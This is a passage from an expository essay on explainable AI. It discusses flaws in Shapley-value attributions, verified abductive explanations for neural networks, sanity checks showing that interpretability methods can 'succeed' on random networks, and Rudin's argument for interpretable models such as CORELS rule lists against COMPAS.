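Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" as explanations and will lead people to examine the wrong features. Another criticism is that SHAP only approximates the exact Shapley values for most models. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared SHAP's results with the exact values on models small enough for exact calculation, and the feature rankings almost never matched.

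The signs of the scores offer a partial defence. Feature 1 has a positive score and the other three have negative ones. When feature 1 is 1, the tree always outputs 0, so an output of 1 is possible only because feature 1 is 0 here. The positive score correctly reflects that this value works against the output the tree gave. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence, arguing that feature 1 neither secures the output nor helps to change it. They also found that in 11.7 per cent of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one with the same sign.

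Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a cleaner example with two binary features. The output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is 1 − 6α if feature 2 is 0 and 1 + 2α if feature 2 is 1, where α is any positive number. For the input (1, 1), fixing feature 1 guarantees the output, and feature 2 is irrelevant. Fixing feature 1 first raises the average output from 1 − α to 1, while fixing it after feature 2 lowers the average from 1 + α to 1. The two effects cancel, so the only relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores α, which can be as large as one likes. The outputs are ordinary numbers, so the example also avoids critics' objection to treating class labels as numbers. The paper shows that models whose output changes only gradually with their input can have the same problem.

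These examples refute the interpretation that a high score marks a feature that keeps the output fixed. They don't show that the scores are wrong as shares of the difference from the average, which is how their formula defines them. Advocates of Shapley values have argued that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero. This is still true if "no influence" means that the feature never makes a difference in any combination with others. Feature 1 of the tree does make a difference for other inputs, and it is decisive for the input (0, 1, 0, 0).

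The term "irrelevant" can also mislead people. The refused loan applicant scored −6 in the points table and needed −4. She lost one of those points because her accounts were young. One fewer late payment, credit use below 40 per cent, or two more accounts in good standing would each have got her the loan, so each of these features is a change set by itself. Older accounts alone would have brought her only to −5, so the age of her accounts is irrelevant in the logicians' sense, although it lowered her score. It also affects what she should do next, because with older accounts she would need only one more account in good standing instead of two. The logical definition depends only on whether a change of any size could reverse the decision, so it excludes a feature that only makes the necessary change smaller.

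The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the two kinds of explanation should agree. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* states that they should be expected to agree because both measure what features contribute, and concludes that Shapley values should not be the theoretical basis of feature attribution at all. The examples support the narrower claim that the scores can mislead people about which features belong in a rule-based explanation. The impossibility theorem similarly concerns conclusions that people draw from correct scores.

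Another way to defend Shapley values is to keep the formula and replace *v*. Shapley's axioms determine the formula for a given *v*, but not which *v* to use. Marques-Silva and Huang themselves suspect that the usual *v* takes account of sets of features that should not count. One alternative is to set *v*(*S*) to 1 if fixing *S* guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. In the tree, *v* rises from 0 to 1 when the last of features 2, 3 and 4 is fixed. Each of them is last in a third of the orders, so each scores 1/3, and feature 1 scores 0. An irrelevant feature always scores 0 on this definition, because adding it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one.

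Létoffé and colleagues point out that several repairs published by Yu and colleagues and by Biradar and colleagues no longer produce SHAP scores. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proposes a replacement that requires a list of every abductive explanation, which makes it hard to compute for complex models. It also argues that any version of Shapley values that respects relevance is unlikely to have a fast algorithm, even for a class of logical circuits where ordinary Shapley values have one. Repaired scores also leave out information, such as the point the applicant lost for her young accounts.

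### Proofs for neural networks

A table with sixteen rows is enough to answer every question about the tree. For a neural network that classifies images, researchers use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input within a given range changes the output. The basic algorithm starts with every pixel fixed at its current value. For each pixel in turn, it releases the pixel and uses the verifier to check whether the output can now change. If the verifier proves that it cannot, the pixel stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes it again. One pass is enough to leave a sufficient and minimal set of fixed pixels, because releasing more pixels can only make the output easier to change.

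Under the classic definition, a free pixel can take any value. Work on neural networks usually restricts it to within a small distance ε of its current value, which makes the proofs more feasible. The algorithm still needs one query per pixel, or 784 for a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST dataset. Each query is an NP-complete problem, and the worst-case running time of known methods grows exponentially with the size of the network.

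The result also depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the pixels. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) compares ordering rules on a small network that recognises traffic signs. The explanations averaged 737 pixels with an earlier rule and 352 with one of the paper's own rules. Both sets had the same guarantee of sufficiency, so a person who received only one of them could easily misjudge how much of the image mattered.

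*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) reduces the computation each query needs by running it on a smaller network. The method merges neurons that behave alike and tracks the error this introduces, so the smaller network produces a range for each output instead of a single number. The true output always lies within this range. If the range for the predicted class stays above the ranges for all the others, the proof on the smaller network also holds for the original.

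Their simplified example has two classes and three inputs, with the values (0, 1, 1). The network outputs 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2, so it predicts class 2. With inputs 2 and 3 fixed and input 1 free, merging all three neurons of the hidden layer gives a range of 12–28 for class 1 and 31–59 for class 2. The ranges do not overlap, so inputs 2 and 3 are sufficient. With only input 3 fixed, the ranges widen to 4–28 and 17–59. They now overlap, but this does not show that input 3 is insufficient, because the overlap may come from the merging. The algorithm therefore refines the network by merging only two of the neurons. The ranges shrink to 8–22 and 37–55 and no longer overlap, which proves that input 3 is sufficient by itself.

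This method finds the same explanation as the basic algorithm in less time. It cut the average time per image by 41 per cent on MNIST, to about two minutes, and by 56 per cent on traffic signs, though these still took nearly three hours each.

Bassan and colleagues also checked two faster methods, Anchors and SIS, which look for sufficient sets by sampling altered inputs. Over 100 images, 25 per cent of the sets from Anchors were truly sufficient on MNIST, 17 per cent on traffic signs and 3 per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. SIS did worse on all three, with 22, 6 and 0 per cent. Both methods are designed to find sets that are sufficient or nearly so, whereas this test counts a single exception as a failure. Still, the results show that users cannot treat the output of either method as a guarantee. Anchors took about half a second per MNIST image, and an explanation with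 a guarantee took more than 200 times as long.

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards. De Palma and colleagues' algorithm, FAVEX, gains speed by reusing work from one query to the next and by testing pixels in groups where that saves time. They tried it on a network with 17 million parameters from earlier work on certified training, which trains networks so that a verifier can prove they resist small changes. Under the standard definition, an explanation took about four hours per image on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10. The verifier had 60 seconds for each query, and whenever it ran out of time, the algorithm had to keep the pixel in the explanation. Every pixel in the explanations was kept for this reason, and none because the verifier had found a change that altered the output. The explanations covered 452 of the 784 pixels on MNIST and 731 of the 1,024 on CIFAR-10,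 but it is unknown how many of those pixels were necessary.

De Palma and colleagues therefore relax the definition by separating the pixels that are known to matter from the unresolved ones. Unresolved pixels are allowed to vary in later queries, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the output. With this relaxed definition, an explanation took an average of 74 minutes on MNIST and 109 minutes on CIFAR-10. The MNIST explanations contained on average 207 pixels for which the algorithm had found such a change and 249 unresolved ones. Each average covers only three images, so the figures give only a rough idea of the computing time required.

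In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) try to do without an order. They object that choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. Their method releases many pixels at once. Because pixels that are harmless individually may change the output together, it calculates an upper limit on how far each pixel could raise a rival class relative to the predicted one. If, for every rival, the limits for a group of pixels add up to less than the predicted class's margin over that rival, the whole group can be released. Finding the largest such group is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs as many items as possible without exceeding a weight limit.

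The limits are conservative, so the remaining pixels are sufficient for the original network, but some may be unnecessary. Boumazouza and colleagues estimate how many are unnecessary by searching for changes that alter the output. They report smaller explanations and shorter running times than VeriX+, the leading earlier method, and say they are the first to produce explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier.

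### Limits of the guarantee

The classic definition of an abductive explanation covers every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur. In the points table, the number of accounts in good standing belongs to the refused applicant's only abductive explanation, because with enough extra accounts the bank would have lent to her. If she could realistically open only one more, the guarantee would cover applicants she could never become. A single impossible combination that changes the decision is enough to force a feature into the explanation. Restricting the free features to a small region around the input avoids many of these cases, but for an image classifier, the proof then covers only images nearly identical to the original.

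An abductive explanation must also rule out every other class, even if confusion with that class would be harmless. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) consider a network that recognises a stop sign. The network could most easily confuse the sign with "no passing", but mistaking it for a 60 km/h limit would be far more dangerous. Their method, ViTaX, lets the user name the dangerous class. It selects the pixels that most influence a switch to that class, then proves that small changes to those pixels cannot cause the switch. This guarantee is weaker than that of an abductive explanation because it holds only if all the other pixels stay unchanged.

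The size of explanations is a further difficulty. De Palma and colleagues show a standard explanation of a handwritten digit that covers so much of the image that they call it too large to be meaningful. The pixels known to matter form a much smaller group and suggest how the digit could turn into another one. These are interpretations of a single image by the people who designed the method. Bassan and colleagues judge explanations by size and computation time, and note that the preference for smaller ones is a common assumption in the literature. Size is thus the kind of proxy that Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to validate with people first.

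A short, correct explanation may not help much either. The applicant's explanation consists of her late payments, her credit use and her accounts in good standing. It proves that the bank would have refused anyone with the same three entries, so she could use it to show that nothing else in her file was needed for the decision. But it doesn't distinguish the accounts, which counted in her favour, from the two entries that counted against her, and it doesn't show that she would have got the loan with credit use below 40 per cent.

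## Explanations found in untrained networks

Abductive explanations and counterfactuals relate a model's inputs to its outputs. To learn how a network gets from one to the other, many researchers look for concepts and mechanisms in its activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it runs. But according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

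### The salmon and the random network

The title refers to a 2009 brain-scan study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. An MRI analysis divides the brain into small volumes called voxels and tests each one for a relation to the task. With methods common at the time, some of the salmon's voxels significantly predicted the emotional situations.

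The cause was a failure to correct for multiple comparisons. If a test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, running it on 10,000 voxels that contain no signal will produce about 500 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each voxel would need a p-value below 0.000005 instead of 0.05.

For the modern version, the researchers took BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and gave it random weights. They ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and averaged the activations over each sentence. In one analysis, they reduced each layer's activations to principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and tested whether each component correlated with the labels. Some correlations were significant at the 5 per cent level. In the other,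 they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from one layer's activations. The probe did better than guessing on sentences it hadn't been trained on.

The correlations repeat the salmon study's error because they are not corrected for multiple comparisons. The researchers left out the correction on purpose, and they do not expect such weak correlations to survive it. The probe's accuracy, however, need not be due to chance. A random BERT still assigns each word its own string of numbers, so the average over a sentence preserves some information about which words it contains. A probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. It would be wrong to conclude that the network had computed the sentiment, because the information was already in the words.

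### Random networks as a control

The paper's most direct remedy is to run the same analysis on random networks and see whether the trained network does better. Let *T* measure how well an explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe. With *B* random networks of the same architecture, the test computes

*p* = (1 + number of random networks whose *T* is at least as high as the trained network's) / (*B* + 1).

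If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough for *p* to fall below 0.05, since its smallest possible value is then 1/21.

The researchers applied this test to the trained BERT, with 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks. Sentiment probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks on any layer. Their advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, so the result does not show that BERT learns nothing about sentiment. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only those on the middle layers passed.

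A third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from Pythia-160M, a small language model. This time the researchers kept the trained word embeddings, the numbers with which the model first represents each word, and randomised only the layers that process them. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Probes on the output of the random layers explained about 38 per cent, and the final trained layers did clearly better than that. Randomising the embeddings as well would instead have tested whether training had contributed anything at all.

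A test against fully random networks limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent for each analysis, and a researcher who tests twelve layers still has to correct for multiple comparisons. The paper's claim that no dead salmons can remain after such a test is therefore too strong.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran earlier controls of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using heat maps meant to show which pixels matter to an image classifier. In one test they randomised a network's weights from the output layer downwards. In another they trained the network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. A map that hardly changes in these tests cannot be explaining what the model learned. Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed. Its maps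 resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after much of the network was randomised, although the signed scores no longer correlated with the original ones.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that these results depend on the images. Guided backpropagation also passed when tested on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Researchers have since raised the worry about untrained networks for methods that examine a network's internals. Sparse autoencoders split a model's activations into many features, in the hope that each will match a concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used them on language models with random weights and found apparently interpretable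 features. Sutter and colleagues proved that methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can also succeed on random networks.

### Two paths to the same output

Several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network even when it beats every random control. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out among the candidates, so these explanations are not identifiable. The impossibility theorem for feature scores covers the reverse case, in which one set of scores fits two models that behave in opposite ways.

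*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network. Its input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if *A* or *B* is 1. The output therefore always equals *X*, and either node alone is enough to produce it.

A circuit is a part of a network that someone proposes as the mechanism behind one behaviour. The usual test is to switch off everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. If *B* is fixed at 0, the output is *A*, which equals *X*, so the circuit {*A*} passes. By the same reasoning {*B*} passes, and so does {*A*, *B*}. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 even when *X* is 1. More data would not distinguish the three successful circuits, since they give the same output for every input.

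Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits. Here, that rule excludes {*A*, *B*}, the only circuit that includes both working paths, and leaves {*A*} and {*B*} tied. Swapping the names of the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so any preference that treats the nodes alike must rank {*A*} and {*B*} equally.

Intervening on single nodes resolves the ambiguity. Suppose *X* is 0 and the researcher sets *A* to 1. If {*B*} were the circuit, *A* would play no part and the output would be 0, but the network outputs 1. Setting *B* to 1 instead refutes {*A*} in the same way.

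| | Output for *X* = 1, no intervention | Output for *X* = 0, *A* set to 1 | Output for *X* = 0, *B* set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {*A*} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit {*B*} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit {*A*, *B*} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) also recommends the most concise faithful explanation, but it defines faithfulness more strictly. An explanation must contain enough detail to reconstruct what each component it covers does, and should cover as many components as possible. By that standard, an explanation that leaves out *B* is incomplete, however well it predicts the output.

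The example is easy because it is obvious which nodes to change. In a large network, a redundant path may become active only for certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose it. Researchers have found that language models sometimes behave normally after losing a component that seemed important, because other components compensate.

### Counting circuits in toy networks

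Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured the ambiguity in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

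Next they interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that is consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two logical formulas for XOR and searched the network for places where it might carry out the intermediate steps. To test each placement, they copied activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked that the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 placements with perfect scores, including at least one for each formula. Interventions therefore don't guarantee a unique explanation, although they are enough to identify one in the two-path example.

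In another XOR network, some of the ambiguity comes from redundancy. Either of two neurons in the first hidden layer could carry the step "at least one input is true", much as *A* and *B* both carry *X*. Many interpretations differ much less than this. In one circuit, the last hidden layer has a neuron *P* that is on unless both inputs are true, and a neuron *Q* that is on when the inputs are equal. The output neuron can be interpreted as computing either "not *Q*" or "*P* and not *Q*". These disagree only when *P* and *Q* are both off, which no input can cause, because *Q* is off only when the inputs differ, and *P* is then on. The totals are therefore not evidence of tens of thousands of substantially different algorithms.

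Even so, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, and no network had only one. These are undercounts, because the search skipped the denser circuits. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, though not beyond four gates. Spare capacity thus seems to be part of the cause of the multiple interpretations, which is one reason to study language models trained with sparse weights.

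Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Unlike random BERT, which has no mechanism for judging sentiment, these networks contain a mechanism for computing the gate, even though training did not put it there. The explanations are therefore not dead salmons in the strict sense.

The evidence from larger networks is more limited. The researchers trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone. They accept that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale needs to show why.

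### Explanations as stand-in models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general framework in which an explanation is a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in that answers questions about the network. The researcher first declares a distribution μ over the questions that matter, a class ℰ of admissible explanations and a measure *D* of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation *e* is its average over the questions:

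*L*(*e*) = E[*D*(the network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)], with *q* drawn from μ.

The best explanation is the member of ℰ with the lowest error. If the lowest error is high, no explanation in ℰ describes the network well. If several explanations share the lowest error, the problem is not identifiable, and the researcher should report all of them.

In the two-path network, ℰ contains the four circuits, and *D* can be 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. Suppose *X* is 1 half the time. If μ contains only ordinary runs, {*A*}, {*B*} and {*A*, *B*} all have an error of 0, and the empty circuit has an error of 1/2. Now suppose half of the questions concern ordinary runs, a quarter concern runs with *A* set to 1, and a quarter concern runs with *B* set to 1. The circuit {*A*} is wrong when *B* is set to 1 and *X* is 0, so its error is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The circuit {*B*} has the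 same error, while {*A*, *B*} still has an error of 0 and is now the unique best explanation.

The calculation also shows why narrowing the questions cannot make an explanation identifiable. As long as some candidate answers every question correctly, removing questions can only allow more candidates to tie with it. Restricting ℰ can help, for example by allowing only very simple probes, but the researcher then has to defend the restriction. The framework allows researchers to choose μ and ℰ so that a favourite explanation comes out best, but it requires that readers can see the choice. The final step, a comparison with random networks, applies to any kind of explanation.

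The framework is more useful for stating the problem than for solving it. Probe accuracy and the standard tests of circuits are special cases of it, which makes their assumptions easier to compare. But the paper's experiments cover only probes, and its one example of restoring identifiability has two internal nodes. The framework also excludes studies of what people understand, so an explanation could have the lowest possible error and still be too complicated for anyone to use.

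### A causal model as the ground truth

Karimi (2026) argues in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that the field already has a ground truth, a correct explanation to compare methods against, but has neglected it. Many researchers blame their disagreements on the lack of one. In Karimi's view, the ground truth comes from a structural causal model, which consists of a set of variables, an equation for how each depends on its causes, and a probability distribution for outside influences. From such a model, one can calculate the effect of an intervention or what would have happened to a particular person if something had been different.

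Karimi groups the field's questions into six, two each about the data, how the model works and individual decisions. He then offers proofs that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for answering all six accurately and completely. The proofs establish less than this suggests. He defines an accurate and complete answer as the one that the true causal model gives, so sufficiency follows almost immediately. For necessity, he assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions, so a wrong model must answer at least one of them incorrectly. In effect he assumes identifiability, the property that Méloux and colleagues found missing from the usual tests of mechanisms.

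Karimi presents the theorems as an ideal that, like the best possible classifier, researchers approximate but almost never reach. He concedes that finding a causal model from data may be as hard as the original problem. Hidden common causes can mislead the search, and without experiments several causal graphs may fit the same data equally well.

Karimi also distinguishes a causal model of the network from a causal model of the world. Researchers with access to a network have its complete causal model, because they can read every weight and change any activation. They lack a simplification that people can follow, and he agrees that billions of low-level steps need grouping into larger units. Nobody has the causal model of the world, which is the one that matters for advice. For instance, the refused loan applicant might be advised to open another account, based on a counterfactual that ignores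 the resulting drop in the average age of her accounts.

### Different purposes

One objection to searching for a single correct explanation is that people want explanations for different purposes. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions, and they don't have to reject either one as false. Karimi partly accepts this view, since he allows that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns or biases.

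*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic position that researchers are free to choose the purpose, which determines μ and ℰ, but that which explanations then do best is a matter of fact. An engineer who only wants to predict the two-path network's output can use either {*A*} or {*B*}, but neither is enough if she wants to suppress the behaviour. If she relies on {*A*} and removes *A*, nothing changes, because *B* still passes *X* to the output. Differences in purpose also can't account for the conflicts in the XOR networks, because Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the type of explanation fixed.

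A more radical pragmatist could say that an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the model. This is reasonable for an engineer who can test the explanation by using it, provided she also checks whether an explanation from a random network would have seemed equally helpful. It is less reasonable for the refused applicant, who cannot run such tests. If two incompatible explanations of the bank's model fit equally well, the bank can give her the one that makes the bank look better, and she cannot find out about the other.

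## A three-rule model against COMPAS

If the bank's model were itself a short list of rules, nobody could offer the applicant a flattering explanation in place of the true one. This is the attraction of the second reform, which replaces black boxes with models that people can read. The best-known example comes from American courts, where judges use a score called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in decisions about bail and parole. COMPAS estimates whether someone will be arrested again after release, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that an algorithm called Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists (CORELS) found in data from Broward County, Florida:

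1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

If none of the rules applies, the list predicts no arrest. Rudin describes the two models as equally accurate. She compares them qualitatively, saying that they have similar true and false positive rates and similar true and false negative rates on the Broward County data.

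The list would predict an arrest for a hypothetical 22-year-old male defendant with two prior offences. The first rule does not apply to him because of his age, but the second does. His age and his prior offences together form the only abductive explanation, and changing either one alone could reverse the prediction. The list would predict no arrest if he had one prior offence or were 24. If one of the offences on his record belongs to another man with the same name, he can show the judge that the mistake changed the prediction.

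A COMPAS score requires more than 130 entries. If each entry has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about 73 per cent of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error, compared with about 3 per cent of forms with three entries. Rudin reports that typing errors have sometimes decided bail outcomes. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to consider it separately, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. The three-rule model leaves it out too, but anyone who reads the rules can see that.

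COMPAS, however, is an unusual black box. Experts designed it by hand, without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and according to Rudin its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy brought no gain in accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a complicated learned model would be more accurate than three rules. Rudin cites other research that found standard and interpretable machine-learning methods about equally accurate at predicting several kinds of reoffending.

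### How CORELS finds the best list

CORELS looks for the list *f* that minimises

error(*f*) + λ × (number of rules in *f*),

where the error is the fraction of past cases that the list gets wrong and λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Older methods add conditions one at a time, taking whichever looks best at each step. Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

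Trying every list is possible only for the smallest problems. With 100 candidate conditions, there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ordered lists of ten. CORELS avoids most of this work by using theorems to rule out large groups of lists at once, running fast bit-level computations, and storing intermediate results.

Some bounds of this kind follow directly from the objective. Suppose that λ is 0.01 and that the best list so far has three rules and an error of 30 per cent, for a total of 0.33. Another list begins with two rules that misclassify 32 per cent of all defendants. Later rules cannot correct those mistakes, because the first rule that applies decides the case. Every list with this beginning must therefore score at least 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34, so the algorithm can discard them all without examining them. It can also ignore lists of 33 rules or more, because their penalty alone is at least 0.33. It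 can drop any rule that decides fewer than 1 per cent of cases, because removing it would add less than 0.01 to the error and reduce the penalty by 0.01.

The search ends when it has proved that no other list is better than the current one. On the Broward County data, this took less than a minute. The proof applies only to the training data, the chosen λ and the candidate conditions. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, notes that CORELS needs yes-or-no features, so someone has to divide age into brackets before the search begins. Different brackets might lead to a better list.

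The proof also says nothing about future defendants, but a result from statistical learning theory does. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, present it as the Occam's razor bound. If an algorithm picks a model from a finite collection of size *N*, using *n* independent past cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*].

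With 10,000 cases, a million possible lists and δ = 0.05, the last term is 2.9 percentage points. With 10¹⁰⁰ possible models, it rises to 10.8 points. Restricting the choice of models therefore limits the risk of overfitting, which is fitting accidents of the training data that will not recur. It does not guarantee that any model in the collection fits well.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

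Rudin's argument, much like that of Afroogh and colleagues, begins with a second model that imitates the black box. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so an explanation that remains separate from the black box must be wrong in some cases.

Rudin also argues that an explanation that is sometimes wrong cannot be trusted in a particular case. If the imitation agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, one defendant in ten gets a wrong explanation and cannot tell that it is wrong. Even if a court ran both models on his case and found that the outputs matched, the explanation could still be wrong, because two models can give the same output for different reasons. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Both features are correlated with race in the datasets Rudin has worked with, so an imitation that relied on race could match most of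 the outputs and still give a false account of the computation.

Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016. Its reporters fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. She considers it "entirely possible" that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Neither side can check the formula, because it is secret. She proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

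These two steps are convincing for imitation models, but not for verified abductive explanations or counterfactuals, which can be correct without reproducing the whole model. Rudin objects that counterfactuals do not help people combine a score with information from outside the database. If a judge knows that an offence was much worse than the charge suggests, learning that one fewer prior offence would have changed the prediction doesn't help her decide how far to adjust for that.

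The argument therefore depends heavily on its last step, that a transparent model of equal accuracy often exists. If black boxes were much more accurate, a hospital might reasonably accept unexplained predictions that saved more lives. Rudin says a widespread belief in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability has discouraged researchers from trying to build interpretable models. As an example of this belief, she reproduces a chart from DARPA's announcement of its explanation programme. The chart shows accuracy falling as interpretability rises, but it has no units and is not based on data.

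Her claim mainly concerns structured data, such as tables with columns for age or debt. In 2018, FICO held a contest in which entrants were to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models predicted default as well as black boxes, and an additive model from a team that included her won the FICO Recognition Prize. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 per cent. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

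On this basis, Rudin proposes a law that would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both versions would require measuring the accuracy gap, and the weaker one would be useful even where the gap is large.

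### The Rashomon set

Rudin's theoretical reason for the last step is the Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model whose error is close to the best available:

*R*(ε) = {*f* : error(*f*) ≤ lowest error + ε}.

Rudin suggests using the error of boosted decision trees, which are among the most accurate methods for tabular data, as the benchmark. When data is limited, it is often impossible to tell which model is best because many predict almost equally well. If these models are numerous and varied, some of them are probably close to a simple function, which would then predict almost as well too. As evidence that such sets of models are often large, she notes that very different algorithms tend to achieve similar accuracy on the same dataset.

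A large set of accurate models probably contains a simple one, but it need not. Suppose an outcome depends on whether a person answers "yes" to an odd number of 20 questions. Many neural networks could compute this perfectly, but a few short rules would do no better than guessing, because each rule would ignore some questions, and the answer to any one of them can reverse the outcome. Records from courts and banks are unlikely to follow such a pattern, but the example shows that the argument cannot be a proof. Rudin presents it as a theory with the testable prediction that accurate interpretable models will turn up in many fields.

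Models in the set can also disagree about many individuals, even though their accuracy is nearly equal. Suppose the best model misclassifies 3,000 of 10,000 defendants and ε is one percentage point. Another model in the set could then misclassify 3,100. If the two never make a mistake about the same person, they disagree about 6,100 defendants. Real models share many mistakes, so they usually disagree about far fewer.

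Rudin and Carlson show a readable decision tree for the same task, predicting arrest within two years. Like the CORELS list, it predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior crimes and no arrest for anyone aged 26 or over with three or fewer. For younger people with three or fewer, the tree also considers juvenile crimes, which the list ignores. The invented defendant's prediction could therefore depend on which model his court adopts. Rudin regards this variety as an advantage, since experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. For the defendant, a choice among models replaces the ambiguity among explanations of a black box, but he can at least see which model the court chose and argue for another.

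### Additive models and boosted trees

Much of the recent evidence concerns additive models, in which each feature contributes separately. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model adds up the contributions as log-odds and converts the total into a probability. A reader can view each contribution as a curve that shows how the prediction changes with a feature such as age or debt. A points table is a simple case in which the curves jump by whole numbers. Rudin describes one that the RiskSLIM algorithm learned for predicting arrest within three years of release. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests and one for being aged 18 to 24, so the invented defendant would score at least two, which corresponds to a risk of at least 73.1 per cent. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a more flexible additive model that builds its curves out of many small steps. It can also include pair terms,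 shown as two-dimensional heat maps, for features whose effects depend on each other.

The usual opaque competitors for tabular data are XGBoost and LightGBM. Both add up the outputs of many decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Krishnamoorthy compared them with an EBM and three compact methods on 40 yes-or-no prediction tasks. One of the compact methods, RuleFit, selects rules from a collection of trees and gives each rule a weight. The other two are versions of Krishnamoorthy's own method, IAIML, which combines patterns of one or two conditions. The study measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

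| Model | Mean rank, all 40 datasets | Mean AUC, 24 real datasets | Mean AUC, 16 synthetic datasets | Mean number of components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 2.75 | 0.9080 | 0.9350 | 3,273 |
| LightGBM | 2.80 | 0.9094 | 0.9295 | 3,415 |
| XGBoost | 3.20 | 0.9079 | 0.9301 | 1,708 |
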